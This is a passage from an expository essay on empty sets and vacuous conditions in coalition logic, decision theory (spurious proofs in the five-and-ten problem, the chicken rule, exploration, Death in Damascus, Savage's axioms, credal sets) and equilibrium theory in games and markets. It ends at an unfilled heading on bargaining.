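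Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a coalition's action as available only if it has at least one possible outcome. When the game has ended, the empty function still exists but is not available, so no coalition can force anything, not even W. The rule makes the empty coalition behave like 0 instead of ⊤.

The requirement that every coalition always has an available action is called seriality. It is one of three assumptions about games that Chen and colleagues consider, following earlier work by Li and Ju:

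| Assumption | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Seriality** | Every coalition has an available action in every state. | Rock-paper-scissors has ended. |
| **Independence** | Coalitions with no common members can combine any of their available actions. | Two people can each sit on the only chair, but not at the same time. |
| **Determinism** | Each available action of the grand coalition has exactly one outcome. | Someone tilts a table, and the vase on it may or may not fall. |

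Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight classes of game frames, which assign a game to each state. Four of these classes allow games to end. Independence and determinism hold vacuously in a state with no available actions, so a game that ends can still satisfy both.

Two of Pauly's conditions fail when the game has ended. Safety fails because no coalition can force W. N-maximality fails because the empty coalition can't force the complement of X and the grand coalition can't force X. In Coalition Logic, the formula ¬[N]true now means that the game has ended, whereas Pauly's axioms make it false everywhere. To keep N-maximality for deterministic games, we need to add an exception such as "or the game has ended".

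Chen and colleagues use four conditions for all eight classes:

- If the empty coalition can force anything, exactly one of the sets it can force is minimal.
- No coalition can force ∅.
- If a coalition can force X, it can force some subset of X that lies inside the empty coalition's minimal set.
- A coalition can force everything that a smaller coalition inside it can.

The first condition contains an "if", so it holds vacuously when the game has ended. When the game continues, the first and third conditions together imply that the empty coalition has a smallest set that it can force, as in the repair of Pauly's theorem. The last condition used to follow from safety and superadditivity. If C can force X, any new members can force W, so together they can force X ∩ W, which is X. This argument fails without seriality and independence, so the last condition has to be assumed separately.

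Seriality adds the condition that every coalition must be able to force something. Independence adds superadditivity. Determinism adds the condition that each of the grand coalition's minimal sets must contain one outcome, and that together these sets must cover the empty coalition's minimal set. Adding all three conditions gives exactly the truly playable effectivity functions.

Chen and colleagues prove that with two players, these conditions identify exactly the effectivity functions that come from each of the eight classes. The conditions are necessary for any finite number of players. Earlier work characterised two of the classes, the one that keeps all three assumptions and the one that drops only independence. For the other six, it is still unknown whether a similar theorem holds with more than two players.

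### What two players cannot reveal

Chen and colleagues also study actual powers. An actual power of a coalition is the exact set of outcomes that one of its available actions leaves possible. In their example, a robot can open a gate, close it, or leave the decision to a second robot. If delegation works, the first robot's actual powers are {open}, {closed} and {open, closed}. If delegation is broken and always closes the gate, the first robot has only {open} and {closed}. The first robot can force the same sets in both cases, because a robot that can force {open} can also force {open, closed}.

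For two players, they again find four conditions that apply to all eight classes, plus extra conditions for each assumption. One of the four is that the empty coalition has at most one actual power. With three players, these four conditions are no longer sufficient, even if we drop all three assumptions about games.

Their counterexample has players a, b and c, who can act together in a way that leaves exactly t₁ and t₂ possible. The only actual power of {a, b} that contains both outcomes is {t₁, t₂, u}, and the only one of {a, c} is {t₁, t₂, v}. Player a's part in the joint action must leave open every outcome that either pair's part leaves open, so it must leave open t₁, t₂, u and v. But a's only actual powers are {t₁, t₂, u} and {t₁, t₂, v}, so no game matches the list.

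The four conditions miss this because they only restrict single coalitions or relate a coalition to a larger one that contains it, and neither {a, b} nor {a, c} contains the other. With two players, whenever two coalitions share a member, one contains the other. A condition on coalitions that overlap without containment would therefore be vacuous, and no two-player example could show that it was missing.

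## Options the agent is certain not to take

An agent with several options has only one in effect if it is certain which one it will take. This can happen even if every set in the model has more than one element, and the options may lead to very different worlds. To choose well, the agent has to compare that option with the others, but some ways of evaluating an option fail when the agent is certain it won't take it.

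### Dividing zero by zero

Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent should expect if it learns that it takes that option. The expected utility of option a is

EU(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) × value(a·e)

where the sum runs over all environments e. The conditional probability P(e | a) is normally the ratio P(e and a) / P(a).

In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, Pruss (2026) describes a coin that pays an agent $5 on heads and $1 on tails. Before the toss, the agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that the probability of tails is 3/4. Leaving it fair has an expected value of $3, and loading it has an expected value of $2. A perfectly rational agent is therefore certain to leave the coin fair, so P(load) = 0. But then P(heads | load) is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare the two options and has no reason to be certain that it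 will leave the coin fair. Once it is uncertain, the probabilities are defined again, and the same comparison makes it certain to leave the coin fair.

The ratio is undefined because too many numbers fit. P(heads | load) should be the number we multiply by P(load) to get P(heads and load). If P(load) is 0, P(heads and load) is also 0, so every number fits, which is similar to vacuous truth. The correct value of 1/4 fits, but so does 1, which would make loading the coin look worth $5.

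In a later post, *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss considers the reply that real agents are never perfectly rational, so they always have some chance of slipping and taking the worse option. He isn't entirely satisfied with it. However small, that chance can cause a different problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it learned that it was going right, it should conclude that it was malfunctioning, which would have other bad consequences. The agent therefore goes left, even if the right path is better. The chance of a slip makes the conditional probability defined, but the agent then calculates the value of going right while malfunctioning.

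Another repair is to treat conditional probabilities as primitive instead of defining them as ratios. The agent can then have P(heads | load) = 1/4 even though P(load) = 0. Hájek prefers this approach in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, and Popper functions are one way to formalise it. But the rules of probability don't require the correct number. They allow any probabilities conditional on loading that are consistent with each other, so the 1/4 has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how loaded coins behave.

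That knowledge may not be enough if taking an option would imply something about the agent. A comment below Pruss's first post adds a one-cent bonus for any agent that is incapable of choosing irrationally. Suppose such an agent evaluates loading the coin. It could reason that it gets the bonus whatever it does, so loading is worth $2.01. It could also reason that an agent that loads the coin is capable of choosing irrationally and gets no bonus, so loading is worth $2.00. Primitive conditional probabilities allow both answers.

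### Agents that don't predict their own choices

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn reject the step that leads to P(load) = 0. They hold that an agent should not assign any probability, even zero, to the options it is choosing between. Spohn's simplest argument is that such probabilities are useless, because the agent picks the option it likes best regardless of how probable that option is.

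In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that options an agent is certain not to take also leave it without a choice. Suppose an agent prefers option a to option b, and someone offers it a bet that pays a stake S if it takes a. The agent can take either option with or without the bet. If the bet costs no more than S, taking a and buying the bet is at least as good as any other combination. The highest acceptable price is therefore S. If we measure probability by the ratio of this price to the stake, the agent's probability for a is 1.

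Levi also holds that if an agent is certain it won't take an option, that option isn't available to it. So b is unavailable, and a is the only option left. The principles of rational choice, which should separate good options from bad ones, then have nothing to exclude. Levi accepts that this isn't a contradiction, but says it would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", so he instead gives up the probabilities the agent assigns to its own choices.

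The argument depends on measuring probabilities by bets, which is unreliable when the bet affects the event being bet on. Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, also rejects using bets to measure an agent's probabilities for its own options. Hájek adds that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. While it deliberates to find that out, it can give every option a positive probability.

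A more serious problem is how many other probabilities the agent would have to give up. Suppose the umbrella agent thinks its coat will get wet with probability 0.1 if it takes the umbrella and 0.5 if it doesn't. If it also thinks the overall probability of a wet coat is 0.3, its probability of taking the umbrella must be

(0.3 − 0.5) / (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.5

If an agent can't assign a probability to taking the umbrella, it can't assign one to getting a wet coat either. Rabinowicz gives the general formula and notes that Levi and Spohn accept this consequence. The agent may also have had good evidence about its choice before it began to deliberate, and starting to deliberate doesn't weaken that evidence.

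The Levi-Spohn thesis also doesn't solve the problem for evidential decision theory by itself. If P(load) doesn't exist, neither does the ratio that defines P(heads | load). Levi accepts only theories that use probabilities of consequences given an option without deriving them from the option's probability. The thesis therefore requires something like primitive conditional probabilities, and the same question arises about where their values come from.

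### Why a proof-searching agent takes $5 instead of $10

Some researchers have tried to replace conditional probabilities with proofs. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and the universe's, and it looks for proofs about the payoff it will get if it takes each action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains the appeal of this method. The universe may contain several copies of the agent, and a proof about what follows from the agent's output must account for all of them, so the designer doesn't need to tell the agent where they are.

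In these proofs, "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, the conditional is true whatever amount it mentions.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem with two short programs. Here, "act" means what the agent takes and "pay" means what it gets.

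- **Universe:** if act = 10, pay 10. If act = 5, pay 5.
- **Agent:** search for proofs of statements of the form "(act = 5 → pay = x) and (act = 10 → pay = y)", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If the search finds one with x greater than y, take 5. Otherwise, take 10.

This looks like a safe design, because the agent takes the $5 only if it has a proof that doing so pays more. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It states that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "is provable":

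□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "(act = 5 → pay = 5) and (act = 10 → pay = 0)". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose P is provable. The search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent takes 5.
2. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take 10. So P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the two programs, which the formal system can describe. The system can therefore prove □P → P.
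4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. The agent finds a proof of P, or another proof with x greater than y, and takes 5.

No step proves anything false. The statement "act = 10 → pay = 10" is also provable, directly from the universe's program. It doesn't contradict "act = 10 → pay = 0", because both are true of an agent that takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, since it makes $10 look like a bad choice only because the agent doesn't choose it. Searching longer doesn't help, because the agent still finds the proof.

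A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, so step 4 requires a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one and applies it to a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. When the program plays against a copy of itself and the length limit is high enough, both copies find such a proof and cooperate. As with P, finding the proof makes its conclusion true, but here the result is good.

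The five-and-ten agent is slightly rigged, because it takes $10 by default and needs a proof only to take $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts the first proofs it finds and takes the action that looks better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the honest proofs are very short. But this result depends on the universe being simple. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that we can insert a long computation into the part of the universe's program that pays $10. The honest proof then has to include the steps of this computation, while the spurious proof doesn't need them and stays about as short as before.

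### Taking whatever you can prove you won't take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to block spurious proofs. Before comparing its actions, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove "act = 10 → pay = 10" from the universe's program. If it could also prove "act = 10 → pay = 0", the two statements would together imply that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so the formal system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system proves only true statements. The only payment the agent can prove for each action is therefore the one the program actually gives, and the agent takes the $10.

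The agent never has to carry out the threat, but it does need to know that no proof exists. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a statement is provable. No computer program can do this for every statement. The rule would also be dangerous in a system that can prove false statements, because the agent would do something terrible if it mistakenly proved that it wouldn't.

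Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows why it is hard to do without the chicken rule. In this model, the agent asks the oracle about possible payments for each action in a fixed order and records the first payment it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an action, every payment is provable for that action, so it records whichever one it asks about first. An agent that first asks whether taking the $5 pays 5 and whether taking the $10 pays 0 takes the $5, while an agent that starts with the highest possible payment for both actions takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest payment for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result in all universes of this kind. This order works like the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

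Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because it works by sabotaging the agent's knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own program would keep it. The result about search orders also assumes that the formal system can prove what each action really pays. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where this assumption fails:

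- **Universe:** if act = 1, pay 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Otherwise, pay 5.
- **Agent:** take action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "act = 1 → pay = 10". Otherwise, take action 2.

Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. But if the agent takes action 1, it has found a proof in Peano arithmetic that "act = 1 → pay = 10". Peano arithmetic also proves that act = 1, because the agent's proof can be verified within it. It therefore proves that pay = 10, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0.

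Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "act = 1 → pay = 0". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This time, the spurious conditional doesn't come from a proof that the agent won't take action 1. There is no such proof, because with it Peano arithmetic could prove that some statement is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency. The chicken rule applies only when there is such a proof, so adding it to the agent's program doesn't change the result.

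### Exploring with a small probability

Another way to prevent certainty is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. No option then has probability zero, and an agent that faces similar choices many times can learn from experience what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is like the chicken rule with probabilities instead of proofs.

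Exploration is better than being unsure about one's hardware, because the agent tries the other options and doesn't have to imagine being broken. But the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, and the result may be different when it takes the same action as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may not predict the theft or may see no point in punishing it, so stealing looks profitable. If the agent decided to steal because of this evidence, the interviewer would see that in its code and not hire it.

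Copies of the agent cause the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and the two explore independently. When the agent explores, the copy usually doesn't, so the contents of the second box don't depend on what the agent tries. Taking both boxes then always looks $1,000 better. But an agent that adopts this policy usually finds the second box empty, because the copy has the same policy.

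If both copies explored at the same moments and in the same way, the agent would learn that taking one box pays more. But cousin_it objects that giving them a shared source of randomness amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Proof-based agents were an attempt to avoid having to tell it.

### Evaluating options by their causal effects

Causal decision theory avoids the problem by not asking what the agent would learn from taking an option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it replaces the ordinary conditional probability of a state given an act with a causal probability. One version starts with hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's options. If K is such a hypothesis, the expected utility of option a is

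EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × (value of a if K is true)

In the coin example, the agent is certain of a single hypothesis, that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and a loaded one with probability 1/4. Loading the coin is therefore worth 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2. The probability that the agent loads the coin doesn't appear in the calculation, so it can be zero.

Pruss thinks causal decision theory has the same problem as evidential decision theory. This is true if we calculate the value of option a under hypothesis K by conditioning on a and K together, because that combination also has probability zero. The theory avoids the problem only if each hypothesis directly specifies what would happen under every option, including those the agent won't take.

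In the five-and-ten problem, causal evaluation replaces the agent's output in the universe's program with 10 and runs the rest unchanged, so the payoff is 10. We never combine "act = 10" with the agent's source code, so there is no contradiction from which to prove that the payoff is 0.

But someone has to supply the causal hypotheses. We know which part to replace because we described the universe as a program with a place for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that dividing the world into the agent and everything else is most of the task, and an agent inside the world can't simply observe where the division lies. The states also have to be independent of the agent's acts. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who considers two states, passing an exam and failing it. Not studying is more fun in both, so it looks like the better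 option, but only because the comparison ignores that studying affects whether the student passes.

When a program contains copies of the agent, it is hard to say what counts as the agent's act. The program for Newcomb's problem in Slepnev's post runs the agent twice, once to predict the choice and fill the boxes, and once to make the choice. If we replace only the output of the second run, the contents of the boxes stay fixed and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. If we replace both outputs, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Causal decision theorists normally replace only the output of the second run, because the choice doesn't cause the prediction.

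## Empty choice sets and boundary cases in decision and game theory

Causal decision theory can evaluate an option that the agent is certain not to take, but it may fail to recommend any option. Decision theorists and game theorists usually prevent such failures by assuming that some set is nonempty or that the agent has something to gain. Some of these assumptions are only a way to avoid stating an exception, while others are strong claims about agents. We can tell the two kinds apart by removing each assumption and checking what no longer holds.

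### Menus without a best option

A choice function takes a menu of options and returns those that the agent may choose. Theorists usually require it to return at least one option from every nonempty menu. If the menu is finite and the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, the menu has a best option, so the requirement is met automatically.

An infinite menu may have no best option. *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium* (Border, 2000) includes an example in which a consumer can have any amount of a good from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and always prefers more. For any amount x on the menu, (1 + x)/2 is also on the menu and is better, so the set of best options is empty.

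Adding the amount 1 to the menu solves the problem, which is why theorists often assume that menus include their endpoints. The assumption is a convenience, since the consumer could also settle for 0.999 and lose almost nothing. Settling for slightly less doesn't work for an agent who can name any whole number of dollars and receive that sum, because whatever number it names, it could have had a million dollars more. Here, requiring that some option be best amounts to claiming that such menus never occur.

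### Death in Damascus

A finite menu can also leave an agent with nothing to choose if the theory evaluates each option on the assumption that the agent takes it. In a case Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the traveller will choose and is waiting there. Dying has a utility of −10 and surviving 0.

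| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | −10 | 0 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | −10 |

An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. *Back to ratificationism?* recounts that adding a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory was popular in the early 1980s. But neither of the traveller's options meets this requirement. Whether the traveller decides to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, Death is in the chosen city and the other option would be better.

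The philosopher Brian Skyrms allows deliberation to end in indecision. On his model, the value of being undecided is the weighted average of the options' expected utilities. A traveller evenly undecided between the cities expects −5 from each city and from staying undecided, so has no reason to change. With this way of valuing indecision, every decision problem has a ratifiable option or a stable state of indecision.

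Schwarz objects in *Decision problems without equilibria* that Death may also foresee how the indecision will end. An undecided traveller is then certain to die, which has a value of −10. But the traveller doesn't know where Death is waiting, so firmly choosing either city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. Indecision is therefore unstable too, and nothing meets the theory's requirements.

A comment below the post proposes a different diagnosis. If we add indecision as a third option worth −10, an equilibrium still exists that gives indecision probability zero and each city probability 1/2. But being evenly split between the cities is itself indecision, so the theory both requires indecision and rules it out. Schwarz replies that the contradiction arises only if we value the even split by averaging the values of the two cities, which ignores how bad it is to be undecided.

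### May a theory permit nothing?

Schwarz considers four things a theorist could say when there is no equilibrium:

- Every option is forbidden, and the agent is in a dilemma.
- The requirements don't apply, so nothing is forbidden and nothing is permitted.
- It is indeterminate which options are permitted.
- A backup rule decides which of the remaining options are permitted.

Every option can be forbidden without contradiction. An agent can face requirements it can't satisfy, just as a person can make two promises that can't both be kept. But the traveller will end up in one of the two cities anyway, and saying that both options are forbidden doesn't help in choosing between them. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, which should cover as many cases as possible.

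Permitting nothing is especially hard to accept when some options are clearly worse than others. Suppose Death predicts firm decisions correctly 60% of the time, but always foresees how indecision will end. A firm decision is then worth −6 and indecision −10. The traveller should surely make a firm decision, but neither city is ratifiable, because after deciding on one, the traveller would expect −4 from the other. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) holds that, in a version of Death in Damascus, one option is rational even though it isn't ratifiable.

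A backup rule that applies only when no option is ratifiable may fail to apply because a bad option is ratifiable. In Schwarz's example, the god Dionysos predicts where a traveller will go. Going to Aleppo or Damascus carries only a mild penalty, and only if Dionysos has predicted that city. The bad option is a third city, Homs, where the traveller will face torture. If Dionysos has predicted Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities.

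| | Predicts Aleppo | Predicts Damascus | Predicts Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| **Damascus** | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| **Homs** | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is ratifiable, because a traveller who decides on it expects −20 there and −25 elsewhere. The set of ratifiable options is no longer empty, so the backup rule doesn't apply and the traveller has to choose torture. Without Homs as an option, the rule would have let the traveller choose a city where the likely loss is 1.

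Schwarz is undecided about this case. One could defend going to Homs as one might defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that the prediction is already fixed. One could also first evaluate groups of options, such as "Aleppo or Damascus", and then choose within the best group. In any case, requiring choice functions to be nonempty is a substantive claim here, because it implies that the agent always has at least one rationally permissible option.

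### An agent who doesn't care what happens

The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. In his theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes his fifth postulate, P5, as requiring "at least one pair of consequences" such that the agent prefers one to the other. To compare two consequences, we compare the acts that produce them in every state. P5 therefore implies that at least one state exists, because without states the only act is the empty function.

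Savage infers probabilities from bets. Each bet pays the better of two consequences if a given event happens and the worse one otherwise. Event B is at most as probable as event C if, for any such pair of consequences, the agent doesn't prefer the bet on B to the bet on C. For example, if the umbrella agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it is sunny, it considers rain more probable.

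Without P5, there may be no better and worse consequence to bet with. Every event is then vacuously at most as probable as every other, so the certain event is at most as probable as the impossible one. No probability measure agrees with these comparisons, because that would require 1 ≤ 0.

If an agent is indifferent among all consequences, every probability measure is compatible with its preferences among acts. For example, if each consequence has a utility of 3, every act has an expected utility of 3, whether the probability of rain is 0.2 or 0.9. According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), most of Savage's theorem is trivially true in this case, but the probability measure is no longer unique.

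*Great Expectations. Part I* states P5 in terms of null events. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts when we compare only their outcomes in that event. P5 requires that the whole set of states not be null. Without it, every event could be null, in which case we couldn't infer from the agent's preferences which events it considers possible.

P5 is needed for the probabilities to be unique, not for a representation to exist. A related theorem in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives conditions for a representation to exist. The probability measure in that theorem is unique if the preferences aren't trivial.

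Savage's axiom P5 requires an agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes violates P5, but it isn't irrational and may still have beliefs. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) therefore treats P5 as a structure axiom, which ensures that preferences are rich enough to determine probabilities, rather than as a requirement of rationality. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* similarly explains that P5 lets an agent's beliefs show in its bets. P5 is thus a substantive claim about how much we can learn from an agent's choices, but a theory of how the agent should choose includes it only for convenience.

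### Worst cases when no probability fits

Some agents don't assign a single probability to each event. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), part of Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesian decision theory, represents an agent's uncertainty as a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

This rule explains why people may prefer to bet on an urn they know is half red, even if they have no reason to expect fewer red balls than others in a second urn. Suppose the probability of drawing red from the second urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on that urn that pays $1 if it wins has an expected value of at least $0.30, whether the agent bets for or against red. The same bet on the first urn has an expected value of $0.50.

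Now suppose the umbrella agent accepts one forecast that the probability of rain is at least 0.6 and another that it is at most 0.4. No probability satisfies both, so the credal set is empty. As with an empty set of environments, every option then has a worst-case value of plus infinity. Because all the options tie, a worst-case rule permits any of them, including leaving the umbrella at home or paying a fortune to do so. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, an empty set left no permissible options.

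The empty set is closed and convex, so requiring a credal set to have these properties doesn't rule out an empty one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that the two requirements are conveniences, because replacing any set of distributions with the smallest closed and convex set that contains it doesn't change the agent's decisions. But if the original set is empty, so is its replacement. Nonemptiness is therefore a separate and substantive assumption that the agent's opinions about probabilities are consistent with each other.

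Infra-Bayesian agents can also use more general objects than distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a-measures, which have a probabilistic part and an offset. To evaluate an option, the agent adds the offset to the expected utility from the probabilistic part for each a-measure in the set, then takes the lowest result.

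An empty set of a-measures would still make every option worth plus infinity. We could exclude it by requiring that a payoff of 0 in every state be worth 0. The offset also lets an agent discount a hypothesis without deleting it. If the probabilistic part shrinks to zero, the offset remains and gives every option the same finite value. An agent left with only this a-measure would be indifferent between its options, but it wouldn't expect an infinite payoff.

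### Games in which a player has no strategies

In Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, each player has a finite set of strategies. A strategy profile gives one strategy to each player, and it is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If two players have five strategies each and a third has none, there are 5 × 5 × 0 = 0 profiles. No equilibrium exists because there are no profiles, although it is vacuously true that every profile is an equilibrium.

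A player without strategies has no mixed strategies either, because the probabilities in a mixed strategy must add up to 1 and a sum with no terms is 0. A game without players, like the empty coalition, has exactly one strategy profile, the empty function. This profile is an equilibrium because there is no player who could gain by deviating.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, describe Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise:

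1. For each combination of the other players' randomised strategies, take the set of a player's best responses.
2. Combine these sets for all players. The result is a rule that sends each profile to a set of profiles.
3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives a profile that belongs to its own set. Every player's strategy in this profile is a best response to the others, so it is an equilibrium.

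Kakutani's theorem assumes that there is at least one profile and that the rule never sends a profile to the empty set. A rule that sends every profile to the empty set would satisfy the theorem's continuity and convexity conditions vacuously, but no profile would belong to the set the rule assigns to it. In Nash's proof, the second assumption holds because a continuous payoff has a maximum on the set of randomised strategies, which is closed, bounded and nonempty. If a player has no strategies, there are no profiles, so the first assumption fails and the second holds vacuously.

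We can turn Death in Damascus into a game by making Death a player who wants to be in the same city as the traveller. Each player always has a best response, but without randomisation there is no equilibrium, because one of them always wants to switch cities. If both choose each city with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing, and the traveller's expected utility is −5, as in Skyrms's model. So nonempty best responses aren't enough for an equilibrium, and randomisation makes the set of strategies convex.

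Giving every player at least one strategy is mostly a convenience. If someone can't act, we can model them as a player whose only strategy is "do nothing", which leaves the other players' situation unchanged.

Whether a choice set can be empty matters more in the generalised games that Gérard Debreu introduced in 1952, where the strategies open to one player may depend on what the others do. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a supermarket shopper has to stay within a budget, which depends on wages and prices. Suppose the shopper needs at least $100 of food a week, and the employer can choose any wage from $0 to $200 and prefers to pay as little as possible. The employer pays nothing, so the shopper can't afford the food and has no feasible strategy. Debreu rules out such cases by requiring that every player always have a feasible strategy, whatever the others do, which limits how much harm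 players can do to each other.

*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) uses a generalised game of this kind in its proof. Consumers own shares in firms, and a consumer who had to cover a firm's losses might not be able to afford anything. Arrow and Debreu count a consumer's total share of profits as zero if it would be negative, so that the set of affordable choices is never empty. They show that this makes no difference in equilibrium, where no firm makes a loss because it could shut down instead.

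### A market that can't clear

Arrow and Debreu also need each consumer to own something of value. Kenneth Arrow had discovered the problem with dropping this condition in 1951, in what he called an exceptional case. Border gives a simple example with the same structure, in which two consumers trade two goods, here called tea and milk. Ann has one litre of tea and no milk, and Ben has two litres of tea and one of milk. Ann values a litre of either equally, while Ben wants equal amounts of both and gets no benefit from any excess.

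There are three litres of tea and one of milk. The table shows how much Ann and Ben want to drink in total if milk costs $1 a litre.

| Price of tea | Ann's demand | Ben's demand | Total demand for milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$2** | 2 milk | 1.67 of each | 3.67 |
| **$0.50** | 1 tea | 1.33 of each | 1.33 |
| **$0.10** | 1 tea | 1.09 of each | 1.09 |
| **$0** | unlimited tea | 1 milk and at least 1 tea | 1 |

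No prices make supply meet demand. If tea has any positive price, Ben can sell some of it and buy more than one litre of milk, so there isn't enough milk. If tea is free, there is exactly enough milk, but Ann wants an unlimited amount of tea. If milk is free, Ann wants an unlimited amount of milk.

The problem is the jump in Ann's demand. As long as tea costs less than milk but isn't free, she keeps the one litre, however low the price. When the price reaches zero, her income also reaches zero, but she can afford any amount of tea.

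When tea is free, the set of options that cost less than Ann's own tea is empty, because nothing costs less than zero, but her set of affordable options is not. Hammond (1991), in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, explains why this matters using two kinds of equilibrium. In a compensated equilibrium, no consumer could do at least as well for less money. In an ordinary equilibrium, no consumer could do better with the money they have.

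If tea is free and both keep what they started with, the result is a compensated equilibrium. For Ann, the condition holds vacuously because no option is cheaper than what she has. But the result isn't an ordinary equilibrium, because Ann would prefer two litres of tea and could have them for free. Under the usual convexity and continuity assumptions, a compensated equilibrium is also an ordinary one if every consumer has a cheaper feasible option.

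Giving Ann a little milk restores equilibrium. If she has 0.1 litres, she sells it and buys tea. When tea costs $1/9 a litre, Ann ends up with 1.9 litres of tea and Ben with 1.1 litres each of tea and milk, which uses up all three litres of tea and all 1.1 litres of milk. Any smaller positive amount of milk would also work, at a lower price of tea.

Ann's zero could stand for a survival ration rather than no milk at all, because Arrow and Debreu exclude any consumption too low to sustain life. A consumer who owns only that ration is in Ann's position. Border shows a worse case, in which a consumer needs at least one unit of a good to live but the economy has none, so the consumer has no feasible option. Assuming that consumers always want more doesn't rule this out, because the assumption is vacuously true of a consumer whose set of possible consumption is empty.

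Arrow and Debreu's first theorem excludes these cases by assuming that each person can survive on part of their initial stock and have some of every good left to sell. They call this "clearly unrealistic". Hammond points out that if we count the same good at different times and places as different goods, the assumption would require people to be everywhere at once and live forever. Arrow told Hammond that he and Debreu had both at first overlooked the need for such an assumption, and delayed their joint paper to find a better one.

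Their second theorem makes a weaker assumption about individuals, that each person can supply at least one kind of labour that is always productive. This assumption can still fail if production needs labour and a scarce resource in fixed proportions. More people may then want to work than firms can employ at any positive wage. At a wage of zero, firms would hire, but nobody would work. The supply of labour jumps at zero, as Ann's demand for tea does. The condition that everyone owns something valuable is therefore a substantive and demanding assumption about an economy.

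### Bargaining with nothing to gain

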